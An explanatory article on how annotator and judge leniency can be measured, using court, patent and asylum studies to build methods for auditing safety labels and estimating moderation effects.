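# Measuring the effect of annotator leniency on AI safety classifications

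## How cases reach judges and annotators, and what leniency means

Annotator leniency is the tendency of a person who labels content to pick the milder label where a colleague would pick the harsher one for the same content. In AI safety the two labels are usually "safe" and "harmful". Developers get these labels from paid workers, and increasingly from language models, and use them to build and test chatbots. Economists and legal scholars have long measured the same tendency in judges, patent examiners and doctors. The word adjudicator covers any person or program that decides a case. An annotator is an adjudicator who labels content, and an LLM grader is a language model that does this.

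Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot what words segregationists used in their campaign leaflets. The chatbot quotes a leaflet, including its slurs, and explains who wrote it and for whom. The developer's policy bans "offensive language" but has no rule about quotations. One annotator marks the answer safe because it quotes the slurs as evidence, while another marks it harmful because it contains slurs at all. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) use almost the same case as their example of ambiguous policy wording in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, though they also trace disagreement to misread instructions and differences in values.

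Suppose the developer collected only the "harmful" label. Oesterling and colleagues list three uses for it. It can be training data for a safety filter, a separate model that checks answers before users see them. The filter then becomes slightly more likely to block history lessons. The label can also be a reward signal, which makes the chatbot a little less likely to answer the teacher at all. Or the item can be part of an evaluation, where the answer counts as a safety failure and a model that refuses scores better. The other annotator's label would have the opposite effect in all three uses.

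### What the adjudicators decide

The leaflet case is an example of harm labeling, in which an annotator reads a text and decides whether it breaks a policy. It can be unclear which text the label applies to. Oesterling and colleagues point out that many safety datasets contain both the user's prompt and the model's reply but only one label for the pair. Annotators also sometimes judge the whole exchange when the instructions asked about the reply alone.

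In red-teaming, people or programs try to get harmful output from a model, and a grader decides whether each attempt worked. The share of attempts that count as successes is the attack success rate. Graders will disagree about whether a vague, half-correct recipe for a poison is a success. A lenient grader counts fewer such outputs as successes, and so makes the model look safer than a strict grader would, on the same transcripts.

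Content moderators decide whether a post comes down and whether its author is suspended, temporarily or permanently. According to Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, a typical moderator at an outsourcing firm reviews hundreds of items a day, has seconds for each, and must apply complex policies from memory while those policies keep changing. Platforms also train their automatic detectors on large volumes of labeled content, so human judgments about past posts help determine which later posts the detectors catch.

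### Lotteries in courts and patent offices

Determining whether an adjudicator is lenient requires knowing which cases they received. If one judge jails 50 percent of defendants and another jails 30 percent, the first judge may be harsher or may have received more serious cases, such as armed robberies. If cases are assigned at random, each judge receives about the same mix over enough cases, so a large difference in decisions must come from the judges.

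Some courts assign cases to judges by lottery. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee describes how the clerk used to keep a shuffled deck of 3-by-5 cards, each with a judge's name, and pull the top card whenever someone filed a case. Computers now do the drawing. According to a Federal Judicial Center answer reproduced in *Matching of cases to federal judges* (2013), most district and bankruptcy courts assign cases at random, while others assign them by rotation, subject matter or geography.

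Courts assign cases at random to keep litigants from choosing their judges. In the Western District of Texas, litigants could choose one judge, Alan Albright, with virtual certainty until the court introduced random assignment (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024). Comparing Albright with another judge in those years would largely have meant comparing the litigants who chose him with those who did not. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, tightened its rules on random assignment for suits that seek to block or compel government action (U.S. Courts, *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment*, 2024).

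Court schedules can assign cases to judges almost at random, even without a formal lottery. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, a single judge handles weekday bail hearings, but a rotating group of judges covers the weekends, and everyone whose hearing falls in the same shift sees the same judge. Hearings usually follow within a day of arrest, which leaves little time to arrange for a more lenient judge. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, studied 91,282 of these weekend cases, heard by 146 judges. They compared judges only within the same type of court, year and day of the week, because not every judge was available for every shift. Then they checked whether the rotation worked like a lottery. Defendants' characteristics and charges predicted who was released before trial, as expected, but did not predict how lenient a judge the defendant got.

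Assignment is quasi-random when, within the same queue, place and time, the adjudicator a case reaches is unrelated to the case's content. The Miami-Dade check covers only what the court recorded, so it can detect a failure of quasi-random assignment but cannot fully rule one out. According to Chyn and colleagues, it usually fails because certain judges sit at particular hours or days, or specialize in particular kinds of case.

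Patent offices are the other classic setting. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, asked roughly two dozen current and former US examiners and supervisors how applications were assigned to examiners. The office first sorted applications by technology into "art units", groups of specialist examiners. Within a unit's subclasses, most supervisors then assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. The central office issues those numbers in sequence, so neither applicants nor supervisors could steer a case to a particular examiner. A minority of supervisors gave the oldest waiting application to whichever examiner had just finished one. That practice gives fast examiners more applications, but not a particular kind of application.

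Lemley and Sampat followed nearly 10,000 applications filed in January 2001. Within the same art unit, examiners with eight or more years of experience granted patents about 11 percentage points more often than the newest examiners. The length of the applications gave no sign that the veterans had received better inventions. As a rough outside check, Lemley and Sampat also looked up what the European Patent Office had decided on the same inventions. Among applications that the European office granted, the US examiner's experience made no detectable difference, but veterans were more likely to grant applications that the European office had rejected. The European decisions aren't a gold standard, and Lemley and Sampat don't treat them as one, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with the veterans having received stronger applications.

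Patent applications are not assigned to examiners entirely at random. Righi and Simcoe found that examiners specialize even within art units. Comparisons between examiners can still be valid if assignment doesn't depend on an application's merits, and a specialist in lenses may get good and bad lens applications alike. But grant rates differ between technologies, so researchers have to compare examiners within narrow categories, which can leave too few examiners in each. Sithole (2024), in *A Locally Robust Semiparametric Approach to Examiner IV Designs*, studied one optics unit with 12,919 applications and 77 examiners. After sorting by technology class, subclass and year, half of the applications were in groups with fewer than three examiners.

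In October 2020, the USPTO began using an automated system to assign applications to examiners. According to the USPTO's *Routing and Docketing of Applications* (2022), the software compares an application's classification codes with each examiner's portfolio, and also weighs the size of the examiner's docket and the backlog in the field. When it announced the change, the USPTO said the purpose was to match each examiner's expertise to the technology. Sithole excludes every application that came in under the automated system, and cites research by Pairolero and de Grazia that it effectively ended quasi-random assignment. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) nonetheless describes assignment as "effectively random within technology areas", which is a fair approximation for older applications but looks wrong for recent ones.

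Expert routing is probably good for patents. It is bad for anyone who wants to know what difference the examiner makes.

### Queues for posts and answers

The same conflict arises in safety work, where less documentation is available. Platforms publish their content rules, such as Meta's Community Standards, but Blackwell describes a lack of transparency about enforcement, and companies bind their staff with strict non-disclosure agreements. Only the outline of the process is public: users report some posts, automatic detectors flag others, and outsourcing firms in lower-wage regions do much of the human review. To learn how posts reach individual moderators, an auditor would need the company's queue records.

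Cases in those records may not have been assigned at random, for several reasons. The clearest is language. A post in Burmese has to go to someone who reads Burmese, and if one small team handles all of them, its flag rate reflects both the team's habits and what Burmese speakers happen to post. Assigning posts by topic causes the same problem if some moderators see only self-harm and others only spam. Assigning by expertise is worse, because a company that sends hard cases to senior staff is sorting by difficulty, which is what makes adjudicators disagree. And if annotators can skip items or choose their tasks, they are selecting their cases, much as litigants in Texas selected their judges.

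Cases can still be assigned effectively at random at a later stage. If four Burmese readers share one queue and each takes the next post when free, their cases are about as comparable as those of the patent examiners whose supervisors handed out the oldest file. The four can be compared with one another, though not with the English team. An automatic detector that feeds the queue doesn't harm that comparison, because it changes what all four see in the same way.

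Every annotator can label every item in a dataset, whereas courts rarely have every judge decide every case. Oesterling and colleagues set up their problem this way, with a safe-or-unsafe label from each annotator on each text. Items that more than one adjudicator labels independently are called overlap. With full overlap, random assignment is unnecessary because everyone sees the same content. But having ten annotators label every item takes ten times the labor of having one, and a developer with a million items will be tempted to buy only one label for each. Using programs as adjudicators can make full overlap affordable. *The Patent Lottery* ran 14 AI examiners over the same 100 patent appeal cases and got 1,400 decisions, which no patent office would pay human examiners to produce.

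### Two annotators and a hundred answers

Suppose Ada and Ben each label the same 100 chatbot answers, and the policy clearly classifies 20 as harmful and 80 as safe. Ada flags 30 answers, the 20 harmful ones and 10 safe ones. Ben flags 10, all of them harmful.

The flag rate is the share of cases an adjudicator marks as harmful, so Ada's is 30 percent and Ben's is 10. Because the answers were the same, the gap is a difference in leniency: Ben tends to decide comparable cases in the milder direction. Ada has more strictness, or severity, which is the name in statistical models of raters. (For patents the arithmetic runs the other way. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Leniency Designs*, call the examiner with the higher grant rate the lenient one.)

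Inconsistency is the probability that two adjudicators would decide the same case differently. Ada and Ben disagree on 20 of the 100 answers, the 10 harmful ones that Ben let through and the 10 safe ones that Ada flagged, so their inconsistency is 20 percent. An error is a decision that conflicts with the one the rules require. Ada and Ben each made 10 errors, so they are equally accurate overall, but a filter built on Ada's labels would block three times as much as one built on Ben's.

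Ada and Ben could have flagged equally often and still disagreed. Suppose Ben had also flagged 30 answers, but only 10 of the harmful ones and 20 of the safe ones. He would then have made 30 errors to Ada's 10, and the two would have disagreed on at least 20 answers. They would differ in skill, meaning how accurately an adjudicator tells harmful cases from harmless ones, as distinct from where the adjudicator draws the line.

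Chyn and colleagues have a small model of bail decisions that makes the distinction exact. From the available information, a judge forms a probability $q$ that the defendant would commit a crime or miss the trial if released. Releasing such a defendant costs $a$, detaining a harmless one costs $b$, and rightly detaining someone brings a benefit $c$. Detention is then worth $qc-(1-q)b$ on average and release is worth $-qa$, so the judge detains when

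$$q \ge \frac{b}{a+b+c}.$$

For an annotator, $q$ is the probability they assign to an answer being harmful, and $c$ is set to zero for simplicity. An annotator who thinks a missed harm and a false alarm are equally bad flags any answer with $q$ above one half, while one who thinks a miss is four times as bad flags any answer with $q$ above one fifth. That cutoff is the line, and skill is how well the annotator estimates $q$. Both affect the flag rate, so the flag rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

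An annotator's answer can be wrong only if the rules require a different one, and they require no particular answer for the quoted leaflet until the developer writes a rule about quotation. Indeterminacy is the share of cases for which the rules do not require one particular answer. Two annotators can give different answers in those cases without either being wrong.

All of this arithmetic relied on Ada and Ben seeing the same answers. If they see different ones, their flag rates alone can't show who is more lenient. Suppose Ada flags 35 percent of items in a self-harm queue, where her team's average is 40 percent, and Ben flags 10 percent in a cooking queue, where his team's average is 5 percent. On the raw numbers, Ada looks more than three times as strict as Ben. But most of that gap would remain even if neither team made any errors, because the self-harm queue contains more to flag.

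The standard repair is to subtract the queue's average. Sithole does this for patent examiners, comparing each one's grant rate with the average rate for applications of the same kind. For flags, write $f_{jk}$ for the flag rate of adjudicator $j$ in queue $k$, and $\bar f_k$ for the flag rate of the whole queue. The measure is then

$$r_{jk}=f_{jk}-\bar f_k.$$

Ada comes out at minus 5 points and Ben at plus 5, so Ada is more lenient relative to her team than Ben is relative to his. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call this relative leniency. An annotator five points below a very strict team may still be strict. Nobody can tell whether Ada or Ben would flag more of the same content unless some items or some people cross between the queues. And if Ada's team leader passes her the milder self-harm posts, her minus 5 doesn't measure even her relative leniency.

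To measure how much of a safety classification is due to the content and how much to who judged it, one can assign cases at random and compare the decisions, or give many adjudicators the same case. A 1932 study from New Jersey, which Chyn and colleagues recount, contains an example of each. Among convicted defendants who reached their judges at random, the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7 percent and the most lenient 33.6 percent. The study also describes an experiment in which more than a hundred mathematics teachers graded the same exam, with scores ranging from 28 to 92.

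## Comparing decision rates in courts

The New Jersey figures come from Gaudet, Harris and St. John's *Individual Differences in the Sentencing Tendencies of Judges* (1933). The study covers 7,442 sentences that six judges in one county handed down over nine years, for crimes from larceny to breaches of the state's prohibition law. The judges rotated, so which judge sentenced a prisoner was a matter of chance.

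The widest gap in imprisonment rates, 57.7 percent against 33.6, is between two judges who may not have served in all the same years. Three of the six judges served at the same time for some years, and their rates were 35.6, 33.6 and 53.3 percent. A change in the kind of crime coming to court is a much weaker explanation for the gap among these three.

Some defendants may have avoided the judge the rotation assigned them. Several lawyers told Gaudet and colleagues that repeat offenders facing a severe judge would change their plea, hoping to postpone sentencing until a milder judge took over. If this worked often, the lenient judges sentenced more of the repeat offenders, and the true gap between judges was larger than the measured one. Gaudet and colleagues called their data "suggestive rather than conclusive".

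They also criticized criminologists for comparing city and country offenders by counting how many had been in a reformatory. That count means little unless city and country judges send people to reformatories equally often. The same objection applies to counting harmful chatbot answers without considering who labeled them.

### Federal sentences before and after the guidelines

By the early 1980s, liberals and conservatives in the US Congress agreed that a federal sentence depended too much on the judge. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 set up a commission to write binding guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. The guidelines center on a grid of 258 boxes, with the offender's criminal record along one side and the seriousness of the crime along the other. Each box gives a range of sentences, and the top of the range is only 25 percent above the bottom. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing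 Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) tested whether sentences varied less from judge to judge afterwards.

In 1991 the commission had already compared similar cases from before and after the change, but it matched them by the factors in its own guidelines. Its finding of less disparity therefore mostly confirmed that sentences now followed the guidelines. Unlike random assignment, matching requires a theory of which similarities matter, and people disagree about that (for example, about whether a gram of crack cocaine is like a gram of powder).

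To check that cases were randomly assigned, Anderson and colleagues tested whether the judges in each court office had received the same shares of drug, violent, fraud and other cases. They dropped 23 offices where the shares looked too uneven. Interviews with court clerks had identified four offices that did not assign cases at random, and all four failed the test. That left 77,201 cases in 26 offices, from July 1981 to December 1993. The researchers counted an acquittal or a dismissal as a sentence of zero months because courts randomly assign all cases, including those that don't end in conviction.

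Write $\theta_j$ for the average sentence that judge $j$ gives and $\bar\theta$ for the average in the office. The measure of disparity is the expected gap between two judges in the same office, as a share of that average:

$$D=\frac{E\,|\theta_j-\theta_k|}{\bar\theta}.$$

Anderson and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much judges differ. The model removes the extra spread that chance produces when each judge hears a limited number of cases.

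In 1986–87, the expected gap between two typical judges was about 17 percent of the average sentence of 29 months, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, it was about 11 percent of an average of 35 months, or 3.9 months. The gap fell by about a third as a percentage but only a fifth in months, because sentences had become longer. The fall in months is arguably the one to quote, since it reflects the time prisoners serve.

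It is less clear that the guidelines caused the improvement. They did not yet apply to about half the cases filed in 1988 and 1989, and in 1986 Congress had introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which also limit judges' discretion. In the most cautious comparison, which follows the same judges from 1986–87 to 1989–90, the gap fell only from about 17 to about 13 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Before the guidelines, parole authorities also decided when prisoners were released, and may have evened out some of the differences between judges. The guidelines also did not restrain prosecutors, who choose the charges. A detailed checklist for annotators could have the same weakness if someone else decides, with little oversight, which checklist applies to an item.

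### How often two judges disagree

Two judges with equal averages can still disagree, just as Ada and Ben could with equal flag rates. If one judge gives long sentences for drug offenses and short ones for fraud, and a colleague does the reverse, the measure above could be zero even though the choice of judge would matter a great deal to nearly every defendant.

Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, worked out how much one can learn about disagreement from decision rates alone. Two judges who each rule for the plaintiff in half of all cases might always agree, always disagree, or both decide by coin toss. Their decision rates would be the same in all three situations.

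Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of cases that each judge would decide for the plaintiff if both heard all of them, and let $x$ be the share in which both would do so. The first judge alone favors the plaintiff in $p-x$ of the cases and the second alone in $q-x$, so they disagree in

$$I=p+q-2x.$$

Random assignment lets a researcher estimate $p$ and $q$. It gives no estimate of $x$, because each case goes to only one judge. But $x$ cannot be larger than the smaller of $p$ and $q$, and it cannot be smaller than zero or than $p+q-1$. Putting those extremes into the formula gives Fischman's bounds:

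$$|p-q|\;\le\; I\;\le\;\min(p+q,\;2-p-q).$$

The US Supreme Court is a good test case because the justices vote on the same cases and their actual rate of disagreement is known. In the 2000–2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62 percent. Given only those two rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33 to 91 percent of cases. They actually disagreed in 41 percent. Ginsburg alone voted liberal in 37 percent of cases and Thomas alone in 4 percent, and those 4 percent are why the disagreement rate is above the minimum. If their votes had been unrelated, they would have disagreed in about 55 percent of cases.

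The lower bound is exact only under monotonicity, the assumption that the stricter of two judges is at least as strict in every case. That 41 is much closer to 33 than to 91 is therefore not enough reason to treat the lower bound as a decent estimate. Fischman considers monotonicity implausible for judges in general, though less so within one narrow area of law. Whether it holds also depends on which decisions count as "positive". A judge who rarely sides with employees in ordinary discrimination suits may be the most sympathetic one in reverse-discrimination suits. If a researcher counts every win for an employee as the same kind of decision, the two tendencies cancel and the bounds become less informative.

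Splitting the cases by type can narrow the bounds on disagreement a lot. Suppose two annotators each flag half of a large batch in which half the items concern violence and half concern sex. Their overall rates are consistent with any level of disagreement from zero to 100 percent. But if one flags 80 percent of the violent items and 20 percent of the sexual ones, and the other does the opposite, their rates are 60 points apart within each topic, so they must disagree on at least 60 percent of the batch. The calculation requires no new labels, only the topic of each item and random assignment within each topic. Fischman shows that splitting never widens the bounds, though it doesn't always narrow them.

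Harmful items are often rare, and the upper bound on disagreement can then be misleading. If two annotators each flag 1 percent of the items they see, they can disagree on at most 2 percent, which suggests excellent agreement even though they may never flag the same item.

### Trading errors against open cases

Judges can also be consistent without being accurate. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who get every case wrong in the same way. Adding a third judge who gets every case right would make the court less consistent but lower its error rate.

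To estimate errors directly, one would need to know what the law requires in each case, which is what lawyers argue about. Fischman's way around this is to leave the content of the law open. Suppose the law requires a positive decision in a share $a$ of the cases and leaves a share $d$ indeterminate, so that either decision is acceptable there. A judge who never errs must then have a positive rate between $a$ and $a+d$. A judge whose rate $p_j$ is below $a$ has wrongly refused at least $a-p_j$ of the cases, and one whose rate is above $a+d$ has wrongly granted at least $p_j-a-d$. If $w_j$ is the share of cases that judge $j$ decides, the overall error rate is at least

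$$\sum_j w_j\big[\max(a-p_j,0)+\max(p_j-a-d,0)\big].$$

The value of $a$ is unknown, but for each value of $d$ one can find the $a$ that gives the fewest errors. Fischman calls the plot of this minimum against $d$ the indeterminacy-error curve. The judges' rates rule out any combination of $d$ and error below the curve, but they cannot by themselves rule out those on it or just above it.

Fischman's illustration has seven judges with positive rates of 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 percent. If every case has one right answer, errors are fewest when the correct positive rate is 30 percent, the middle judge's rate. The judges' rates differ from 30 percent by an average of 12.9 points, so at least 12.9 percent of decisions are wrong. If instead no judge ever errs, the judges at 10 and 60 percent must both be within the law, so at least 50 percent of cases must be indeterminate.

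Legal theorists have defended both ends of the curve. Ronald Dworkin held that every case has a right answer, which puts the indeterminacy rate at zero. Some legal realists held that law is nothing more than what courts decide, and on that view a court can't make a legal error. The curve is useful because Dworkin and the realists could both accept it and disagree only about where the court lies on it.

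The curve shows the fewest errors consistent with the judges' decision rates, and the real number may be far higher. With seven judges and one right answer per case, the rates are also consistent with 87 percent of decisions being wrong. Fischman finds such a figure implausible in most settings but thinks something close to it could occur when the law is out of date or the legal system is dysfunctional. A labeling team that keeps applying last year's policy would be a milder case, since its members could agree with one another and still be wrong wherever the policy has changed.

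### Asylum cases in New York

Fischman applied the method to asylum decisions, where *Refugee Roulette*, by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, had already documented large gaps between judges' grant rates. Applicants must show a well-founded fear of persecution. Judges can disagree about what "well-founded" means and about whether to believe the applicant, so "error" here includes mistakes of both law and fact.

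Immigration courts assign cases at random only within a court and a period. Fischman therefore used cases from one court, New York, and one year, 2003, and kept only applicants from China. Fischman also excluded claims raised as a defense against deportation, because many of those applicants were in detention and may not have been assigned to judges at random. This left 2,593 cases.

Some applicants abandoned or withdrew their claims. Many studies drop such cases, but Fischman counted them as denials because applicants gave up more often when they were assigned a strict judge. Dropping them would have made strict judges look more lenient than they were. Items that an annotator skips raise the same problem. An auditor can safely leave them out of the flag rate only if skipping is unrelated to the label the annotator would have given.

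Among the 27 judges with at least 50 cases, one granted asylum in 2 percent of cases and another in 89 percent. The rest were spread fairly evenly in between, so a few outliers can't explain the disparity. Two judges picked at random would disagree in somewhere between 28.8 and 51.7 percent of cases. If each case had one right answer, at least 20 percent of the decisions were wrong. If 20 percent of the cases were indeterminate, at least 10 percent of the decisions were still wrong. At least 84 percent of the cases would have to be indeterminate for no judge to have erred.

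The last figure is the most fragile because it depends entirely on the most and least generous judges, while the 20 percent figure uses all the judges. The gap from 2 to 89 is 87 points, not 84, possibly because Fischman corrects the estimates for chance variation. All these figures come from the conference draft of the article, in which Fischman warned that the method for computing the confidence intervals needed fixing but expected the results to change little. The 99 percent interval in the draft puts average disagreement between 26.6 and 51.7 percent, so most of the uncertainty comes from not observing two judges decide the same case, and very little from the number of cases.

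The right response to such a court depends on where it lies on the curve. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues wanted better screening and training of judges and closer review on appeal, which makes sense if many decisions are wrong. Stephen Legomsky, another immigration scholar, expected only marginal improvements from these measures, partly because he thought many of the cases had no single right answer. Fischman points out that it isn't obvious why an appeals court or a better-trained judge should have the final say in a case that the law leaves open.

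More recent raw rates vary in much the same way. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), from a group that publishes immigration court records, reports that San Francisco judges denied asylum at rates from 1.3 to 91.6 percent over six years. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* reports New York grant rates from 3.9 to 96.5 percent between 2020 and late 2025. These numbers are weaker evidence than Fischman's because they span several years, and judges who sat mainly in one of those years, or heard mainly one nationality, may have had quite different cases from their colleagues. Still, TRAC found New York denial rates from 9.5 to 91.6 percent in 2007, and uneven caseloads alone seem unlikely to have produced gaps that large for so long.

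The overall asylum grant rate has since fallen, to 5.5 percent in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). This is partly because the judges changed, with 279 leaving or losing their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. But among 130 judges TRAC followed from 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied asylum more often than before, by an average of 33 percentage points. The cases may also have changed, so the increase can't be attributed to the judges alone. Still, it is a reason not to treat leniency as a fixed trait. Anderson and colleagues had found federal judges fairly stable before the guidelines, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.75 between a judge's severity in one two-year period and the next.

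Rates this low also narrow the bounds on disagreement. In a court whose judges grant asylum in 5.5 percent of comparable cases on average, two judges picked at random can disagree in at most 11 percent of them, far below even the minimum disagreement rate for New York in 2003. Such a court would be much more consistent than New York's, but its judges could be consistent by wrongly denying the same people every time.

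### When a second judge sees some of the cases

Canada's Federal Court hears appeals from people whom the government has refused refugee status, and its two-stage process makes it possible to learn more about judges than their decision rates show. A first judge decides whether the applicant has an arguable case. Only applicants who pass this stage get a full hearing, usually before another judge. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, used the second decision to check the first. If two first-round judges let through the same share of applicants, but one judge's picks win more often at the full hearing, that judge was better at spotting strong cases.

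Norris estimated that two judges with equal approval rates would still disagree about 13 percent of applicants. For such a pair, approval rates alone give a lower bound of zero on disagreement. Because approvals are rare, a 13 percent disagreement means that an equally severe colleague would have rejected 58 percent of the applicants whom the average judge approved.

That estimate relies on a model of how judges misread the strength of a case. In a later version of *Judicial Errors*, Norris replaced it with bounds that do not assume the mistakes follow a particular pattern. The bounds imply that judges disagree in at least 17 percent of appeals, two and a half times the figure from existing methods. The court approves only 14 percent of appeals. In this court, then, the lower bound from decision rates was a poor guide to actual disagreement. However, applicants rejected by the first judge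 never get a second decision, so the method has to infer what a second judge would have decided.

### Three annotators

The same arithmetic works for safety labels. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 3,000 chatbot answers to Carla, Dmitri and Esther, 1,000 each. Carla flags 20 percent, Dmitri 30 percent and Esther 50 percent. Assume for simplicity that they would flag the whole batch at these rates.

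The annotators' flag rates differ by 10, 20 and 30 percentage points between pairs, so average disagreement is at least 20 percent. Disagreement is this low if Dmitri flags everything Carla flags and Esther flags everything Dmitri flags. It is highest when the flags are spread as evenly as possible over the answers. The three rates add up to 100 percent, so each answer could get exactly one flag. Two of the three pairs would then disagree about every answer, and average disagreement would be 67 percent. Annotators who flagged answers at random at these rates would disagree 46 percent of the time on average, which is within this range, so the flag rates can't rule out that all three are guessing.

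If every answer has one correct label, the number of errors could be smallest if Dmitri's rate is correct. Carla's rate is then 10 points too low and Esther's is 20 points too high, so at least 300 of the 3,000 labels (10 percent) are wrong. If half of the answers are harmful, matching Esther's rate, at least 500 labels are wrong.

If none of the three ever errs, the policy must allow both Carla's 20 percent and Esther's 50. At least 30 percent of the answers, or 900, are then indeterminate. Between these two ends, every additional 10 points of indeterminacy removes at least a third of the original minimum of errors:

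| Answers with no single right label | Fewest wrong labels possible |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 0% |

To decide which row is closest to the truth, the developer has to read the answers against the policy. If most of the disputed answers are quoted slurs like the ones in the history leaflet, and the policy has no rule on quotation, adding one would help more than giving Esther more training. If the policy is clear and Carla keeps missing plain threats, she needs more training.

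Suppose the developer rewrites the policy, deals out a new batch, and the flag rates come back as 30, 35 and 35 percent. The rates are closer together, but actual disagreement may have fallen, stayed the same or risen. The minimum for average disagreement has dropped from 20 percent to about 3 percent, while the maximum is still 67 percent. Annotators who can see the team's average flag rate could produce the same convergence by flagging a little more or a little less, without agreeing on any more answers.

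## Using differences in leniency to estimate what a decision causes

Differences in leniency between adjudicators are unfair to the people whose cases they decide, but researchers can use them to estimate what a decision causes. When chance sends similar people to strict and lenient adjudicators, later differences between the two groups can show the effect of the extra strictness. This is called a leniency design. Chyn and colleagues list 136 such studies in economics, on subjects such as prison, bankruptcy, foster care and disability benefits. One uses differences between graders to estimate how remedial writing affects students' academic performance. None of the 136 is about content moderation, so the moderators below are invented.

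The design needs an outcome for every case. For a post, the outcome is whether its author later breaks the rules. A model learns from all the labels in its training set together, so a single label has no outcome of its own.

### Removed posts and surviving posts

Suppose a platform wants to know whether removing a post makes its author less likely to break the rules again. Comparing authors whose posts were removed with those whose posts stayed up can mislead, because moderators remove the worst posts, and the people who write them would probably break the rules more often whatever the moderators did.

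Following the same commenters over time doesn't solve this. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, points out that a before-and-after analysis can't separate the effect of a removal from the effect of having written a rule-breaking comment. Someone who posts an insult in a heated argument may well be calmer the next day even if the insult stays up.

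Now suppose two moderators share a queue, and each takes the next post when free. Each handles 1,000 posts, all by different authors. The strict moderator removes 40 percent and the mild one 25 percent. Over the next month, 17 percent of the strict moderator's authors break the rules again, against 20 percent of the mild one's. The estimated effect of a removal is

$$\frac{0.17-0.20}{0.40-0.25}=-0.20.$$

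The strict moderator removed 150 more posts and had 30 fewer repeat offenders, which is one fewer for every five extra removals. Dividing by the gap in removal rates is necessary because most posts would have met the same fate with either moderator. The following split is consistent with all the figures above:

| What the moderators would do | Posts each receives | Repeat offenders, strict moderator | Repeat offenders, mild moderator |
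|---|---|---|---|
| Both would remove | 250 | 110 | 110 |
| Only the strict one would remove | 150 | 30 | 60 |
| Neither would remove | 600 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 200 |

In the middle row, removal cuts repeat offending from 40 percent to 20 percent. But a researcher who compared authors whose posts were removed with authors whose posts were left up would conclude that removal raises repeat offending by about 30 percentage points. The two moderators together removed 650 posts, and 250 of those authors (38 percent) broke the rules again. They left up 1,350 posts, and 120 of those authors (9 percent) broke the rules again.

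Researchers could not sort real posts into the rows of this table, because nobody knows what the other moderator would have done with a post. The totals are enough to calculate the estimate, but it applies only to the middle row, the posts that only the strict moderator would remove. It does not cover the posts both moderators would remove, which might be death threats, or the 600 that neither would. It would help a platform decide whether its mild moderators should be as strict as its strict ones, but not whether to stop removing death threats. The table also assumes monotonicity, since it has no row for posts that only the mild moderator would remove.

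The estimate is also imprecise. With 1,000 posts each, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.05, so removal might have no effect. With 10,000 posts each, the same rates would give an interval of about −0.28 to −0.12. Leniency designs need many cases because the decision depends on the adjudicator in only a minority of them.

### What has to be true

The moderator is an instrument, something that changes the chance of a decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Researchers can also create an instrument. In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) reported randomly chosen hateful posts to Twitter, which made Twitter more likely to remove them.

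The moderator is a valid instrument only if assignment is quasi-random. Otherwise, the mild moderator may have received more habitual offenders. Assignment must also affect the outcome only through the decision, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. This condition fails if the strict moderator does anything else that changes how authors behave.

Even a small failure of either condition can matter, because the formula divides the resulting error by the gap in removal rates. With a gap of 15 percentage points, a one-point difference in repeat offending caused by anything other than removal shifts the estimated effect by almost 7 points.

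Researchers can partly check the first condition with balance tests. They run the same calculation but replace the outcome with something settled before the decision, such as the author's number of earlier violations. A removal can't affect earlier violations, so the estimate should be close to zero. If it isn't, the strict and lenient moderators probably received different kinds of authors.

### Leaving out the case at hand

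With many moderators, each one's removal rate can serve as the instrument. Chyn and colleagues write the effect as

$$\beta=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,p)}{\operatorname{Cov}(D,p)},$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $D$ is 1 if the moderator removed the post and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the moderator's true removal rate. With two moderators this reduces to the ratio above. The difficulty is that nobody knows $p$. The standard method, two-stage least squares, estimates each moderator's rate from the data in a first stage and then relates the outcomes to those estimated rates.

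This goes wrong when there are many moderators with few posts each. Suppose they all apply the same standard. A moderator who happens to get several death threats will remove more posts than the others and so look strict. People who post death threats also reoffend more, so the moderators who look strict will have more repeat offenders. The original bias returns because each post affects how strict its own moderator appears. If each moderator had only one post, the measured removal rate would be 0 or 100 percent, matching the decision on that post, and the method would reproduce the obvious comparison between removed posts and posts left up.

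Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule for how much of the bias remains:

$$\text{bias of two-stage least squares}\approx\frac{\text{bias of the ordinary comparison}}{E[F]}.$$

The first-stage $F$ statistic measures how much the moderators' removal rates differ relative to what chance alone would produce. Its expected value, $E[F]$, is close to 1 if the moderators don't really differ. If removal affects everyone equally, two-stage least squares keeps about $1/E[F]$ of the ordinary comparison's bias. (The full formula has another factor, which is usually close to 1.) In the invented example, the ordinary comparison gave about +30 points when the truth was −20, a bias of about 50 points. If $E[F]$ is 10, two-stage least squares keeps about 5 points of that bias and gives about −15. If $E[F]$ is 2.5, it keeps about 20 points and gives about 0, so removal appears to have no effect.

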